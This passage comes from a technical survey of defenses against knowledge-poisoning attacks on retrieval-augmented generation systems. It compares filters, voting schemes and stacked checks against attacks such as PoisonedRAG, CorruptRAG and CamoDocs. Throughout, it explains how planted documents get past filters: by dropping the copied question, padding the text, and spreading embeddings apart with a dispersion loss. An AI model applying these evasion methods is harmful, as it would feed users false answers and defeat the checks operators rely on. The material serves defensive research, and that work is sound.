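The queries may not have contributed much. In a separate test on NQ, documents based on genuine passages got past Kumar and Sahaym's filter 94.8% of the time without any queries, and the filter's AUROC fell to 0.518. If suitable text is public, an outsider who cannot test hundreds of versions on a live system may therefore do almost as well by imitating a genuine document.

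Cheng and colleagues reached a much more favorable conclusion from their own tests of RAGuard against informed attackers. In one test, GPT-4 wrote new versions of the poisoned texts, and in the other, people rewrote them to resemble clean text. The table compares RAGuard's miss rates.

| Poisoned text | NQ | MS-MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original PoisonedRAG | 3.8% | 7.6% | 5.9% |
| Written by GPT-4 | 4.8% | 6.7% | 6.2% |
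| Rewritten by people | 1.7% | 0.8% | 2.3% |

Neither the GPT-4 test nor the human rewriting test clearly removed the copied question. The GPT-4 prompt included the question and the false answer, and asked for text that would lead other models to that answer. It did not mention RAGuard's three tests or ask GPT-4 to leave the question out. The account of the human rewriting describes only changes to style and structure. If the rewriters kept the question or stayed very close to its wording, the similarity test could still have caught the text.

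RAGuard also caught the human versions more easily than the originals on all three collections. An attack designed to evade a filter should do at least as well as one that was not, which suggests that the rewriting did not target what RAGuard measures. The tests show that RAGuard can withstand some changes of style, but they do not resolve the question from Kumar and Sahaym's deletion test.

### What the attacker gives up

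A planted document is often harder to retrieve when it doesn't include the target question. Kumar and Sahaym measured this effect by using Contriever to rank PoisonedRAG's five planted passages for each NQ question against the five best clean ones. The top five contained an average of 4.79 planted passages when those passages included the question, and 2.40 when they didn't. The share of questions for which planted passages filled all five places fell from 86% to 14%.

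These averages agree with the 96% and 48% that *PoisonedRAG* reports for the same collection. However, the drop in retrieval from leaving out the question varies between systems. It was close to zero on HotpotQA. A system with MiniLM-L6, ten retrieved documents and the much smaller NQ corpus still retrieved 93% of the planted documents when they left out the question.

An attacker has to weigh this loss against the better chance of getting past a filter. Multiplying the average number of retrieved passages by each filter's miss rate on NQ gives a rough estimate of how many planted passages the generator would read per question:

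| Filter | Question included | Question removed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8 | 2.4 |
| Copied-question check | 0 | 2.1 |
| RAGuard, re-implemented | 0.9 | 1.8 |

The estimate combines results from two different retrievers, so only the broad pattern is meaningful. The attacker does better by including the question when no filter is running and removing it when either filter is running. Against an attacker who chooses correctly, the simple text search does almost as well as RAGuard and blocks fewer clean documents (2.3% versus 6.1%).

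Even a filter that an attacker can evade therefore has some value, because the attacker here loses about half of the planted text by evading it. But deleting the question is a crude way to evade the filter. On the medical corpus, removing the question and adding padding left only 18% of planted documents retrievable. Documents based on genuine passages of the right length were retrieved 96% of the time, and Kumar and Sahaym's filter caught none of them.

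## Filters that compare the retrieved documents with one another

A planted document that imitates a genuine passage may look normal when a filter checks it alone. But an attacker who plants five documents for one question usually gives them all the same subject and false answer, so they tend to resemble each other. Genuine documents come from different writers, and some are only loosely relevant. A filter can therefore look for retrieved documents that are unusually similar.

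Suppose a retriever returns five documents for the question about OpenAI's chief executive. Documents A, B and C are planted, and D and E are clean. The filter calculates the cosine similarity of every pair. A and B score 0.94, B and C 0.92, and A and C 0.90, while no other pair scores above 0.60. The planted documents stand out as a group even if none has odd wording or a copied question.

This signal depends on two conditions. The attacker must plant several similar documents, and the clean documents must differ from each other.

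### TrustRAG

TrustRAG, which Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2025, compares the retrieved documents with each other and then with the generator's own knowledge:

1. An encoder turns each retrieved document into a vector.
2. An algorithm called k-means sorts the vectors into two groups. It starts with two center points, assigns each vector to the nearer one, moves each center to the average of its group, and repeats until the groups stop changing.
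3. TrustRAG removes a group whose documents are too similar to each other. The default limit is a cosine similarity of 0.88.
4. The generator writes down what it already knows about the question, and TrustRAG removes documents that conflict with it.

In the example, A, B and C have an average similarity of 0.92, so TrustRAG removes all three. The knowledge check in step 4 can also catch a false document that doesn't resemble the others, but only if the model's training covered the subject.

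### RAGDefender

*Rescuing the Unpoisoned* (Kim, Lee and Koo, 2025) proposed RAGDefender, which estimates how many of the retrieved documents are poisoned, then decides which to remove. It doesn't use a language model to judge the documents.

To estimate the number of poisoned documents, N, RAGDefender sorts the retrieved documents into two groups by similarity. It also picks the five most important terms in the retrieved text and counts the documents that contain more than half of these terms. If more than half of the documents do, it assumes that the larger group is poisoned; otherwise, it assumes that the smaller group is. It then sets N to the size of that group.

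RAGDefender then ranks all pairs of documents by similarity and keeps the most similar ones:

number of pairs kept = N × (N − 1) / 2, or 1 if that is zero

RAGDefender computes each document's suspicion score by summing the squared similarities of the kept pairs that include it. It then removes the N documents with the highest scores.

In the example, the groups are {A, B, C} and {D, E}. If A, B and C each contain at least three of the five terms but D and E don't, the larger group is suspect and N = 3. The three most similar pairs are A–B, B–C and A–C. A scores 0.94² + 0.90² = 1.69, B scores 1.73, C scores 1.66, and D and E score zero. RAGDefender removes A, B and C.

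For questions that require facts from several documents, such as those in HotpotQA, RAGDefender estimates the number of planted documents differently. It calculates each document's mean and median similarity to the others, and counts the documents for which both are above the typical values for the whole set. At most two of five documents can have a median above the middle of the five medians, so this version removes no more than two, even if four are planted.

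Kim and colleagues report that RAGDefender reduced the attack success rate on NQ from 89% to 2% when planted documents outnumbered clean ones four to one and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro generated the answers. With GPT-4o, the rate was 3% against each of three attacks, and about 74% of answers were correct. The filter took about 0.8 seconds per question without a graphics processor.

RAGDefender was less effective in some other systems. With six times as many planted documents as clean ones, it cut the attack success rate on NQ from 73% to 5% in SELF-RAG, but only from 89% to 62% in BlendedRAG. On MS-MARCO, BlendedRAG's rate fell from 87% to 78%.

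Kim and colleagues also tested attackers who knew how the filter worked. When the attacker planted twice as many documents as there were clean ones and made them less similar to each other, the attack succeeded on MS-MARCO 97% of the time without the filter and 15% with it. Attacks that replaced words with synonyms succeeded 12% of the time, and those that used paraphrasing succeeded 8%. The results are encouraging, but they come from the filter's own developers, and planted documents outnumbered clean ones.

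### Independent tests of both filters

Kumar and Sahaym ran the released code of RAGDefender and of TrustRAG's clustering stage on PoisonedRAG's NQ documents. They used 100 questions, each with five planted documents, and tested those documents with and without the target question. In one setup, each filter screened the five planted documents and the five best clean ones. In the other, it screened only the five of those ten that Contriever ranked highest.

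| Filter and documents screened | Planted documents removed: question included / left out | Clean documents removed: question included / left out |
|---|---|---|
| TrustRAG clustering, all ten | 99.6% / 98.0% | 12.2% / 12.2% |
| TrustRAG clustering, top five | 99.0% / 85.0% | 9.5% / 7.7% |
| RAGDefender, all ten | 88.4% / 83.0% | 5.2% / 7.0% |
| RAGDefender, top five | 71.4% / 59.6% | 23.8% / 24.6% |

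When the filters screened all ten documents, leaving out the question made little difference, unlike in the tests of RAGuard, because five passages about the same false claim resemble each other whether or not they include the question. In the top-five setup, leaving out the question reduced the number of planted documents retrieved, which gave the filters less repetition to detect.

TrustRAG's high removal rate overstates how useful the filter is. When the planted documents included the question, they usually filled the whole top five, and TrustRAG passed no documents to the generator for 84 of the 100 questions. This prevented the poisoning, but the generator had to answer from memory or decline.

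RAGDefender has the opposite problem. It always keeps at least one document, because its grouping step produces two groups and treats only one as poisoned. If all five retrieved documents are planted, any it keeps will be planted too. Kim and colleagues assume that the retriever returns at least one clean document, but the attacker in PoisonedRAG can often prevent that.

Kumar and Sahaym tested RAGDefender with the small encoder in its released code. The much larger encoder described in the RAGDefender paper might separate the documents better.

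Both filters work worse when clean documents resemble each other. Kumar and Sahaym's own version of TrustRAG's clustering stage blocked 1.4% of clean medical documents but 66.5% of clean financial ones, perhaps because company reports repeat the same phrases and kinds of figures. RAGDefender blocked 11.9% of the clean financial documents.

An attacker can also make planted documents less alike by padding them. On the medical corpus, TrustRAG's clustering stage caught every planted document before padding but missed 78.1% after Kumar and Sahaym added ordinary medical sentences. RAGDefender missed 40.5% of the padded documents and blocked 59.9% of the clean ones, so it removed planted and clean documents at about the same rate. Padding did little to reduce retrieval, as the system still retrieved 84% of the padded documents.

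### When there is only one planted document

If an attacker plants only one document, the retrieved set contains no copies of it. K-means puts it in a group on its own or with clean documents, so the attack is unlikely to create a group of unusually similar documents.

RAGDefender's formulas can lead it to remove a clean document and keep a planted one. Suppose document P is planted, the other four retrieved documents are clean, and the grouping step separates P from the rest. If the clean documents share few key terms, RAGDefender suspects the smaller group and sets N to 1. It then selects the most similar pair of documents and removes one of them. If the clean documents resemble each other more than they resemble P, both documents in that pair are clean, so P stays.

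If at least three of the clean documents contain most of the key terms, RAGDefender flags the larger group as suspicious and sets N at 4. The six most similar pairs may then all be pairs of clean documents, in which case the filter removes all four and leaves only P. These cases follow from the formulas, not from tests, so they don't show how often this would happen. In the main tests by Kim and colleagues, there were always at least as many planted documents as clean ones.

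*CamoDocs* (Jung, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence about TrustRAG. It tested CorruptRAG, an attack that presents its false claim as a correction, against TrustRAG on HotpotQA with Llama-3.1-8B as the generator. The attack's success rate was 30.0% with one planted document and 8.3% with ten, because the extra documents made it easier to detect.

TrustRAG still offered some protection against the single document. The same attack succeeded more often, 85.5% of the time, against a perplexity filter with a very lenient threshold. The knowledge check may account for much of the difference, because Llama-3.1-8B could answer 37% of the HotpotQA questions without any documents, but Jung and colleagues did not test TrustRAG's two stages separately.

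### How CamoDocs works

CamoDocs, an attack that Jung and colleagues published in August 2026, plants several documents that neither copy the target question nor closely resemble one another. The attacker knows the target question and can add documents to the corpus, but has no access to the weights of the retriever or the generator. The attacker uses ANCE, a public encoder, as the surrogate.

A language model writes true passages about the subject and false passages that support the attacker's answer. The attacker splits these passages into pieces and builds each planted document from one true piece and one false piece. The attacker then replaces some words in the true piece to move the documents' vectors farther apart, and leaves the false piece unchanged so that it can still mislead the generator.

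To choose the replacements, the attack tries to increase a quantity called the dispersion loss. If the true pieces have the vectors e₁ to eₙ, their centroid is the average vector, and the loss is their mean distance from it:

c = (e₁ + … + eₙ) / n

L = (‖e₁ − c‖ + … + ‖eₙ − c‖) / n

For example, the vectors (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) have the centroid (0.7, 0.7), and each is 0.14 away from it, so L = 0.14. The vectors (0.28, 0.96) and (0.96, 0.28) are further apart. Their centroid is (0.62, 0.62) and L = 0.48.

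Spreading the documents out makes them harder to retrieve. If the question's vector is (0.71, 0.71), the first two documents each score about 0.99 and the other two only 0.88. Jung and colleagues prove that this trade-off applies to any set of documents. With q as the question's vector:

mean squared distance to q = mean squared distance to c + ‖c − q‖²

The last term can't be negative, so the documents can't all be very close to the question if they are far from each other. An attacker who wants to avoid a similarity filter therefore has to move the documents somewhat further from the question.

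Choosing words only to spread the vectors would produce gibberish, so CamoDocs uses GPT-2 to discard the replacements that make the text least predictable. This filter reduced the average perplexity of the HotpotQA documents from 739 to 401. That is still about 12 times the figure for Qian's *SilentRetrieval*, although the two studies may not have measured perplexity in the same way. The resulting text also contains unrelated names and broken phrases that a careful reader would notice.

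Most of the attack's gain against TrustRAG comes from the dispersion loss, which spreads the vectors. On HotpotQA with Llama-3.1-8B, false text alone succeeded 8.7% of the time. Adding true text and splitting the passages raised this to 11.5%, and adding the dispersion loss raised it to 28.7%. The readability filter added only 0.4 percentage points. Replacing words at random, without the dispersion loss or the readability filter, succeeded 16.3% of the time.

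### CamoDocs against seven defenses

Jung and colleagues tested the attack on three open models (Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mixtral-8x7B), using 1,000 questions each from NQ, HotpotQA and MS-MARCO. The system retrieved five documents per question. CamoDocs and PoisonedRAG each planted ten documents per question, while CorruptRAG planted one. A language model judged whether each attack had succeeded, and in a check on HotpotQA it agreed with human judges 93% of the time.

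Besides TrustRAG, the defenses were:

- A copied-question check, which removes documents containing text very similar to the question.
- Divide-and-Vote and RobustRAG, which process each document separately and combine the results.
- Isolation Forest, which removes the two documents whose vectors are most unusual among the five.
- An LLM filter, which asks a safety-trained language model whether each document is legitimate evidence.
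- A reranker, which rescores the top 100 documents and keeps five.

The table gives the success rates on Llama-3.1-8B for PoisonedRAG, CorruptRAG and CamoDocs, in that order.

| Defense | HotpotQA | NQ | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied-question check | 7.6 / 5.5 / 75.2% | 7.1 / 4.5 / 40.4% | 11.8 / 9.0 / 27.7% |
| Divide-and-Vote | 55.1 / 20.4 / 59.2% | 51.1 / 13.0 / 21.8% | 49.4 / 15.1 / 20.4% |
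| RobustRAG | 52.9 / 50.5 / 53.1% | 41.1 / 29.5 / 25.3% | 45.6 / 20.4 / 20.4% |
| Isolation Forest | 61.6 / 53.2 / 76.1% | 64.7 / 27.2 / 41.7% | 58.7 / 20.1 / 24.5% |
| LLM filter | 60.0 / 71.0 / 71.2% | 58.4 / 51.1 / 35.7% | 58.7 / 59.3 / 29.1% |
| Reranker | 61.7 / 80.5 / 61.8% | 64.6 / 57.3 / 47.3% | 63.6 / 33.3 / 35.0% |
| TrustRAG | 8.2 / 30.0 / 29.1% | 6.1 / 17.1 / 9.1% | 12.4 / 18.5 / 15.6% |
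| Average | 43.9 / 44.4 / 60.8% | 41.9 / 28.5 / 31.6% | 42.9 / 25.1 / 24.7% |

The copied-question check kept the success rate of every earlier attack below 12% on all three models and all three collections. Without an attack, it lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point on HotpotQA and NQ, and by about three points on MS-MARCO. When the earlier attacks used a paraphrase of the question on HotpotQA, a small language model that checked for paraphrases held their success rates to between 6% and 8%. CamoDocs still succeeded 73% of the time against that stricter check.

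On NQ and MS-MARCO, PoisonedRAG did better than CamoDocs under five of the seven defenses and had a higher average on all three models. This is probably because leaving out the question reduces retrieval of the attacker's documents much more on those two collections than on HotpotQA. Adding the question to CamoDocs documents on NQ raised their success rate under Isolation Forest from 41.7% to 71.3%, but reduced it under the copied-question check from 40.4% to 7.2%.

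CorruptRAG's single document worked better against TrustRAG than ten CamoDocs documents did, on every combination of open model and collection. An attacker who knows that a system uses TrustRAG, and that it does not check for copied questions, therefore has little reason to use CamoDocs. The main advantage of CamoDocs is against systems that run that check.

Isolation Forest fails for a different reason. It treats unusual documents as poisoned, but about 94% of the documents retrieved for the HotpotQA questions were planted. When nearly every document is planted, a clean one is more likely to look unusual, so the filter may remove the document the generator needs.

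Jung and colleagues also tested two commercial models, on HotpotQA only. CamoDocs averaged 61.80% on GPT-5.4-mini and 55.09% on Claude-Haiku-4.5.

| Defense | GPT-5.4-mini: PoisonedRAG / CorruptRAG / CamoDocs | Claude-Haiku-4.5: PoisonedRAG / CorruptRAG / CamoDocs |
|---|---|---|
| Copied-question check | 9.2 / 5.9 / 75.5% | 1.9 / 2.0 / 72.2% |
| Divide-and-Vote | 60.4 / 15.2 / 69.4% | 56.5 / 25.9 / 63.7% |
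| RobustRAG | 52.4 / 31.8 / 61.3% | 47.3 / 61.5 / 56.2% |
| Isolation Forest | 62.2 / 56.4 / 75.7% | 61.2 / 29.2 / 72.2% |
| LLM filter | 62.8 / 75.2 / 70.0% | 65.0 / 55.0 / 67.7% |
| Reranker | 61.3 / 82.4 / 56.8% | 62.5 / 48.8 / 45.3% |
| TrustRAG | 5.6 / 19.4 / 23.9% | 3.7 / 3.5 / 8.3% |

The averages depend heavily on which defenses the test includes. On GPT-5.4-mini, CamoDocs leads PoisonedRAG by an average of 17 percentage points across all seven defenses, but by about 9 without the copied-question check. The rate for the defense an operator runs is therefore more useful to them than the average. The averages also come from the collection that suits CamoDocs best.

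Replacing k-means with DBSCAN, another clustering algorithm, did not help TrustRAG. DBSCAN groups only documents that lie close together, and it left almost every document ungrouped. CamoDocs then succeeded 37% to 39% of the time, compared with 29.1% against k-means. Planting 25 documents per question instead of 10 weakened the attack. The vectors crowded together again, and the success rate against ordinary TrustRAG fell to 19.0%.

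### The cost of removing too much

TrustRAG was the strongest of the seven defenses against CamoDocs, but a filter that removes many documents can also remove the benefit of RAG. Results on HotpotQA only partly show this loss, because a model can often answer its questions from training. Jung and colleagues therefore also used NeoQA, a set of questions about fictional news events. They tested 1,157 questions on a corpus of 1,440 articles, with Llama-3.1-8B as the generator.

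| System | NeoQA: documents removed / correct answers | HotpotQA: documents removed / correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | – / 3.28% | – / 37.20% |
| RAG without a filter | 0% / 29.13% | 0% / 49.10% |
| TrustRAG, no attack | 91.48% / 5.79% | 12.78% / 43.70% |
| TrustRAG, CamoDocs attack | 55.19% / 9.08% | 25.54% / 33.80% |

On NeoQA, retrieval improved accuracy by about 26 percentage points, but TrustRAG cut that gain to 2.5 points. On HotpotQA, where the filter seemed to do little harm, it cut the gain by nearly half, from 12 points to 6.5. Even with TrustRAG, CamoDocs succeeded 23.25% of the time on NeoQA.

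Accuracy on NeoQA was slightly higher with the attack than without it. TrustRAG removed fewer documents, and the attack's true passages for this test contained facts supporting the correct answer, which may have helped the generator.

Adjusting TrustRAG's similarity threshold did not solve the problem. Jung and colleagues tried values from 0.10 to 0.99, and accuracy without an attack never rose above 12.62%. Even at the most lenient value, TrustRAG removed 64% of the documents.

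The knowledge check could account for much of this, because the model can't have learned about invented events. The clustering stage may also be responsible, and the test doesn't separate the two causes. Several articles in a small news corpus can cover the same event and resemble each other, much like the planted documents the filter is meant to catch.

NeoQA is an extreme case, and the system answered fewer than a third of the questions correctly even without the filter. But a company's internal documents share some of its features. They are not in the model's training data, and they may include several versions of the same policy. An operator considering TrustRAG should first measure how many clean documents it removes from their own corpus.

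### How realistic CamoDocs is

An outsider can do much of what CamoDocs requires. The attack needs no access to the system's models, and making ten documents takes about 32 minutes on one graphics processor. In the main tests the attacker knows the exact question, but the attack may not require this. When GPT-4o-mini reworded the users' questions on HotpotQA, the attack still succeeded 76.2% of the time.

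The surrogate works less well against some retrievers. On HotpotQA with Llama-3.1-8B, the attack's average success rate across the seven defenses was 60.8% when the system used Contriever, 51.2% with a newer Qwen3 encoder, and 41.0% with OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002. The headline figures all come from Contriever, which is unusually easy to attack.

Planting ten documents for every target question is a more demanding assumption. The attacker must get ten pages or edits into the corpus, twice as many documents as the system retrieves. Jung and colleagues varied the number from 10 to 25 but did not report results for fewer than 10. They added the documents directly to the corpus, so no moderator could reject the strange wording. That wording would be a serious problem for an attacker on a well-edited wiki, but less so on a website the attacker controls.

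The test against perplexity filters was also too easy for the attack to pass. Jung and colleagues set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any clean document retrieved for HotpotQA, which works out at about 20,500. CamoDocs documents average about 400, so they would pass easily, and the attack succeeded 75.9% of the time. A threshold at the 99th percentile of clean documents would block more of them, but the number depends on how common high-perplexity text is in the corpus.

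RAGDefender was not among the seven defenses, so it is unclear whether CamoDocs could get past it. Its developers' own test suggests that RAGDefender can withstand some attempts to spread documents out, but those attempts may have been weaker than the search CamoDocs uses.

GPT-5.4-mini and Claude-Haiku-4.5 are the smaller, cheaper models of their families, so the results may not apply to the most capable models of 2026. A stronger model could help TrustRAG's knowledge check spot false claims, but mainly claims about facts that were in the model's training data.

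## Voting, isolation and stacked checks

Filters that try to remove planted documents may miss some, so another kind of defense limits how much each document can affect the answer. In an ordinary RAG system, the generator reads all the retrieved documents in one prompt, so one planted document can change how it treats the rest. If the generator answers from each document separately, a planted document can affect only the answer drawn from it.

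### RobustRAG

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced RobustRAG, which is built on this idea. The generator answers the question once from each of the k retrieved documents, and the system combines the answers, ignoring any "I don't know" responses. For multiple-choice questions, the system picks the most common answer.

Free-text answers are harder to count, because "Altman" and "Sam Altman runs the company" are the same answer in different words. RobustRAG has two ways to combine them:

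- Keywords: software extracts the keywords from each answer, counts how many answers contain each one, and discards the rare ones. The generator then answers the question from the remaining keywords without seeing any retrieved text.
- Decoding: the generator writes a single answer one token at a time. At each step, it calculates the probabilities of the next token separately for each document, and the system adds them up. One document can add at most 1 to any token's total.

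Both methods cap the influence of each document, whatever it contains. This cap makes a mathematical guarantee possible.

### When the guarantee holds

The guarantee covers an attacker who knows everything, including the defense, the models, the corpus and the question. This attacker can place up to k′ documents at any rank among the k retrieved ones, which pushes out the same number of the lowest-ranked clean documents. A factual question is certified if no such attack can make the system's answer wrong.

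With a majority vote, researchers can check this by counting the answers from the k − k′ clean documents that remain. The correct answer is safe if

votes for the correct answer − votes for the runner-up > k′

because the attacker can add at most k′ votes to the runner-up.

Suppose k = 10 and the question is who runs OpenAI. If the subject is well covered, all ten clean documents might give the right answer. If coverage is patchier, it might be that documents 1, 2, 4, 5 and 8 give the right answer, document 3 is out of date and names someone else, and the other four give no answer.

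| Poisoned documents (k′) | Well covered: right / runner-up | Guaranteed? | Patchy: right / runner-up | Guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 / 0 | Yes | 5 / 1 | Yes |
| 2 | 8 / 0 | Yes | 5 / 1 | Yes |
| 3 | 7 / 0 | Yes | 4 / 1 | No |
| 4 | 6 / 0 | Yes | 4 / 1 | No |
| 5 | 5 / 0 | No | 4 / 1 | No |

In the well-covered case, the guarantee fails when five poisoned documents tie with five clean ones. In the patchy case, it fails at three poisoned documents, because the attacker can use them to bring the out-of-date name to four votes. A new name would get only three votes and lose, but the guarantee has to hold against the attacker's best choice.

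Zhang and colleagues found that few of the top five documents retrieved for NQ questions were relevant, so the right answer to a real question may often have little support. If only two of the five documents support it and a planted document replaces one of them, the vote is tied at one each.

The guarantee also doesn't limit how many planted documents reach the top-k. PoisonedRAG's black-box attack filled 96% of the top five on NQ, which is too many for any vote to withstand. Certifying a question also requires the clean documents and the correct answer, which researchers have for a test set but an operator doesn't have for a live question.

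### RobustRAG in tests

Xiang and colleagues tested RobustRAG on 100 questions from each collection, using documents retrieved from Google Search with k = 10 and one document poisoned. The generators in the table are Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B. Certified accuracy is the share of questions that the system is guaranteed to answer correctly under any attack that poisons one document.

| Questions | Correct without an attack | Certified accuracy |
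|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA, multiple choice | 78% to 81% | 69% to 71% |
| RealtimeQA, short answers | 61% to 71% | 31% to 38% |
| NQ, short answers | 53% to 62% | 26% to 36% |

The guarantee is much stronger for multiple-choice questions than for free text. Certified accuracy fell to zero when five of the ten documents were poisoned. Actual attacks did less damage than the worst case allows. One PoisonedRAG document succeeded against an undefended Mistral-7B on 80% of the short-answer questions from RealtimeQA and 37% of those from NQ. The keyword method cut these rates to 15% and 12%. RobustRAG took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long to answer as ordinary RAG.

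Answering from one document at a time makes it harder to answer questions that require facts from several. RobustRAG can put documents into small groups to reduce this problem, but a planted document then spoils its whole group. Ten documents in groups of three make only four groups, so two planted documents could spoil half of them.

Isolation should weaken attacks such as CorruptRAG, in which the attacker plants a document describing other sources as outdated, because the generator never reads that document alongside them. But in Jung and colleagues' tests with five retrieved documents, a single CorruptRAG document still succeeded against RobustRAG on about half of the HotpotQA questions with Llama-3.1-8B. HotpotQA questions need facts from more than one document, so the planted document may often have been the only one with a complete answer.

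RobustRAG's settings may also have contributed. By default, the keyword method keeps a keyword if its count reaches 3 or 0.2 times the number of documents that gave an answer, whichever is lower. With ten answers the threshold is 2, so a keyword that comes from only one planted document is dropped. With five answers the threshold is 1, so every keyword is kept. If Jung and colleagues used this method with its default settings, it filtered out nothing.

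### Looking for contradictions

Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, also start with separate answers but use them to choose which documents the generator will read together:

1. The generator answers from each document alone, and the system sets aside documents that give no answer.
2. A smaller model trained to recognise contradictions compares every pair of answers.
3. The system finds the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict each other. If two sets are the same size, it prefers the one with higher-ranked documents.
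4. The generator reads that set and writes the final answer.

Suppose documents 1, 2 and 4 name Sam Altman, and documents 3 and 5 are planted and name Tim Cook. Each planted document contradicts all three clean ones, so the largest consistent set is {1, 2, 4}. If document 4 contained no answer, {1, 2} and {3, 5} would be the same size, and {1, 2} would be chosen because its documents rank higher. In such a tie, the planted documents would be chosen if they ranked first and second.

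If clean answers never contradict each other and the model catches every contradiction with a planted one, this method recovers exactly the clean documents as long as they are the majority. The guarantee for an imperfect model is weaker. It allows at most a fifth of the documents to be poisoned, applies only when k is large enough, and assumes that the model's errors are independent. With m clean documents, the error rates must satisfy

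false contradictions between clean answers < μ / m

missed contradictions with planted answers < [(1 − μ)m − 1] / [(1 + δ)em]

where e is about 2.718, and μ and δ are constants chosen for the proof (μ below ½ and δ below 1). To give a sense of scale, with m = 8 and μ = ¼ the limits are about 3% for false contradictions and below 23% for missed ones. The contradiction model that Shen and colleagues used has an accuracy of about 91% on a standard test and 70% on a deliberately difficult one. These figures are not the same as the error rates in the formulas, but they suggest that the limits are demanding.

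Simulations by Shen and colleagues gave more favorable results for small k. They assumed a 5% rate of false contradictions and a 20% or 40% rate of missed ones. The chance of a planted document getting into the chosen set stayed near zero with up to about three planted documents in ten, or seven in twenty.

The independence assumption is harder to defend, and the simulations rely on it too. An attacker's documents all give the same false answer, so if the model fails to detect that this answer contradicts a clean one, it will probably miss similar contradictions. Some attacks may not produce contradictions. The paper's main example of an attack is a seller promoting a product, and an answer that recommends one car doesn't necessarily contradict an answer that recommends another.

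In the main tests, Shen and colleagues planted one document containing an injected instruction and measured how many of 500 NQ questions the system still answered correctly. Each cell gives accuracy with no attack, with the planted document ranked first, and with it ranked tenth.

| Generator | No defense | RobustRAG, keywords | ReliabilityRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 56 / 40 / 14% | 46 / 44 / 44% | 60 / 55 / 58% |
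| Llama-3.2-3B | 58 / 37 / 10% | 51 / 50 / 52% | 60 / 57 / 59% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 67 / 31 / 41% | 60 / 58 / 59% | 66 / 60 / 65% |

ReliabilityRAG protected the system about as well as RobustRAG and lost less accuracy when there was no attack. ReliabilityRAG had a larger advantage on long answers because its generator still reads whole documents instead of keywords. When GPT-4o-mini wrote biographies without an attack, ReliabilityRAG scored 80 out of 100, compared with 61 for RobustRAG and 81 for the undefended system. Shen and colleagues report similar trends for planted false statements.

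Checking every possible set of documents is too slow when k is large, so for k = 50 the system draws 20 random pairs, favoring higher ranks, and looks for contradictions between the answers from each pair. The first-ranked document has about 10% of the total weight, so if only that one is planted, about 81% of the pairs are clean (0.9²). But if planted documents hold the top four ranks, they have about 35% of the weight and only 43% of the pairs are clean, which is less than the majority the guarantee requires.

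This method therefore depends on high ranks being hard for an attacker to reach. That is a reasonable assumption for a large search engine that has fought spam for decades, but a poor one for an ordinary vector retriever, where copying the question into a document can be enough to put it near the top. The experiments don't test this assumption, because the researchers chose the planted document's rank themselves.

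### Sparse attention

*Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention* (Dekel, Tennenholtz and Kurland, February 2026) proposed separating the documents inside the generator. A language model uses attention to draw on earlier tokens as it processes each token. In an ordinary prompt, the tokens of the fifth document draw on the first four documents, so a planted document can alter how the model represents the genuine ones that follow it.

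The defense, called SDAG, blocks attention between documents. The question and the answer can still draw on all of them, so the generator can combine facts from several sources. SDAG needs no retraining, but the operator must be able to change the model's attention settings, so it can't be used with commercial models available only through the vendor's interface.

Dekel and colleagues tested SDAG on 1,000 questions from each of three collections, with a corpus of 21 million Wikipedia passages. They put the planted documents directly among the retrieved ones, so the main results measure only the generation condition. The table gives the ASR for Llama-8B with ordinary attention and with SDAG.

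| Planted documents | NQ: ordinary / SDAG | HotpotQA: ordinary / SDAG | TriviaQA: ordinary / SDAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% / 17% | 68% / 41% | 47% / 20% |
| 1 of 10 | 36% / 10% | 66% / 28% | 41% / 11% |
| 2 of 5 | 52% / 39% | 77% / 63% | 62% / 46% |
| 2 of 10 | 47% / 24% | 77% / 50% | 55% / 27% |
| 3 of 10 | 55% / 43% | 82% / 67% | 66% / 49% |

SDAG helped most against a single planted document. It offers no guarantee, because the answer still draws on every document at once and several planted ones can reinforce each other. Fewer successful attacks didn't always mean more correct answers. With one planted document in five, accuracy on NQ rose only from 33% to 37%. Without an attack, SDAG lowered accuracy until the generator was briefly fine-tuned to work with it.

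The same experiments tested RAGDefender, a filter that removes unusually similar documents. When one of the five retrieved documents was planted, the filter did not help on HotpotQA, where the attack succeeded 70% of the time with it and 68% without it. With ten retrieved documents, the filter reduced the success rate from 66% to 25%.

Combining RAGDefender and SDAG worked better than either alone when three of ten documents were planted. On HotpotQA, the attack success rate was 38% with RAGDefender, 67% with SDAG and 26% with both. RAGDefender removes some planted documents, and SDAG then reduces the influence of those that remain.

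### TriShieldRAG's three layers

Stacking defenses doesn't always add protection. In July 2026, Mohanty and colleagues published TriShieldRAG, which places three checks between the corpus and the final answer:

1. Document screening gives each document a suspicion score based on repeated words and suspicious patterns, and blocks it at 0.5 or above.
2. Trust-based re-ranking scores the remaining documents and drops any below 0.35.
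3. A panel of three language models (Claude, Mistral Small and Llama 3.2) reads the remaining documents. The system accepts an answer if at least two models agree. Otherwise, it drops the least trusted third of the documents and asks the panel once more.

The trust score is

trust = 0.45 × provenance + 0.35 × consistency + 0.20 × relevance

where provenance is a rating of the document's source, consistency measures how many of its words also appear in the other retrieved documents, and relevance is the retriever's score. The three checks use different signals, and Mohanty and colleagues hoped that an attacker would have to defeat them all separately.

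The test used PoisonedRAG's published documents, five per question, on 100 questions from each of two collections, with k = 5. The NQ corpus had 2.68 million passages. In the adapted attack, the attacker left out the copied question that the screening relied on and gave each document an ordinary title, but kept the false passages the same.

| System | NQ: standard / adapted attack | HotpotQA: standard / adapted attack |
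|---|---|---|
| No defense | 79% / 56% | 89% / 86% |
| TriShieldRAG | 1% / 62% | 10% / 85% |

Against the standard attack on NQ, the screening blocked the planted documents for 99 of the 100 questions, leaving almost nothing for the other two layers to block. Each planted document scored exactly 0.5, the minimum for blocking. After the attacker's changes, the scores fell to between 0.10 and 0.31, and all 500 documents passed, as did another 500 for HotpotQA and 500 for MS-MARCO.

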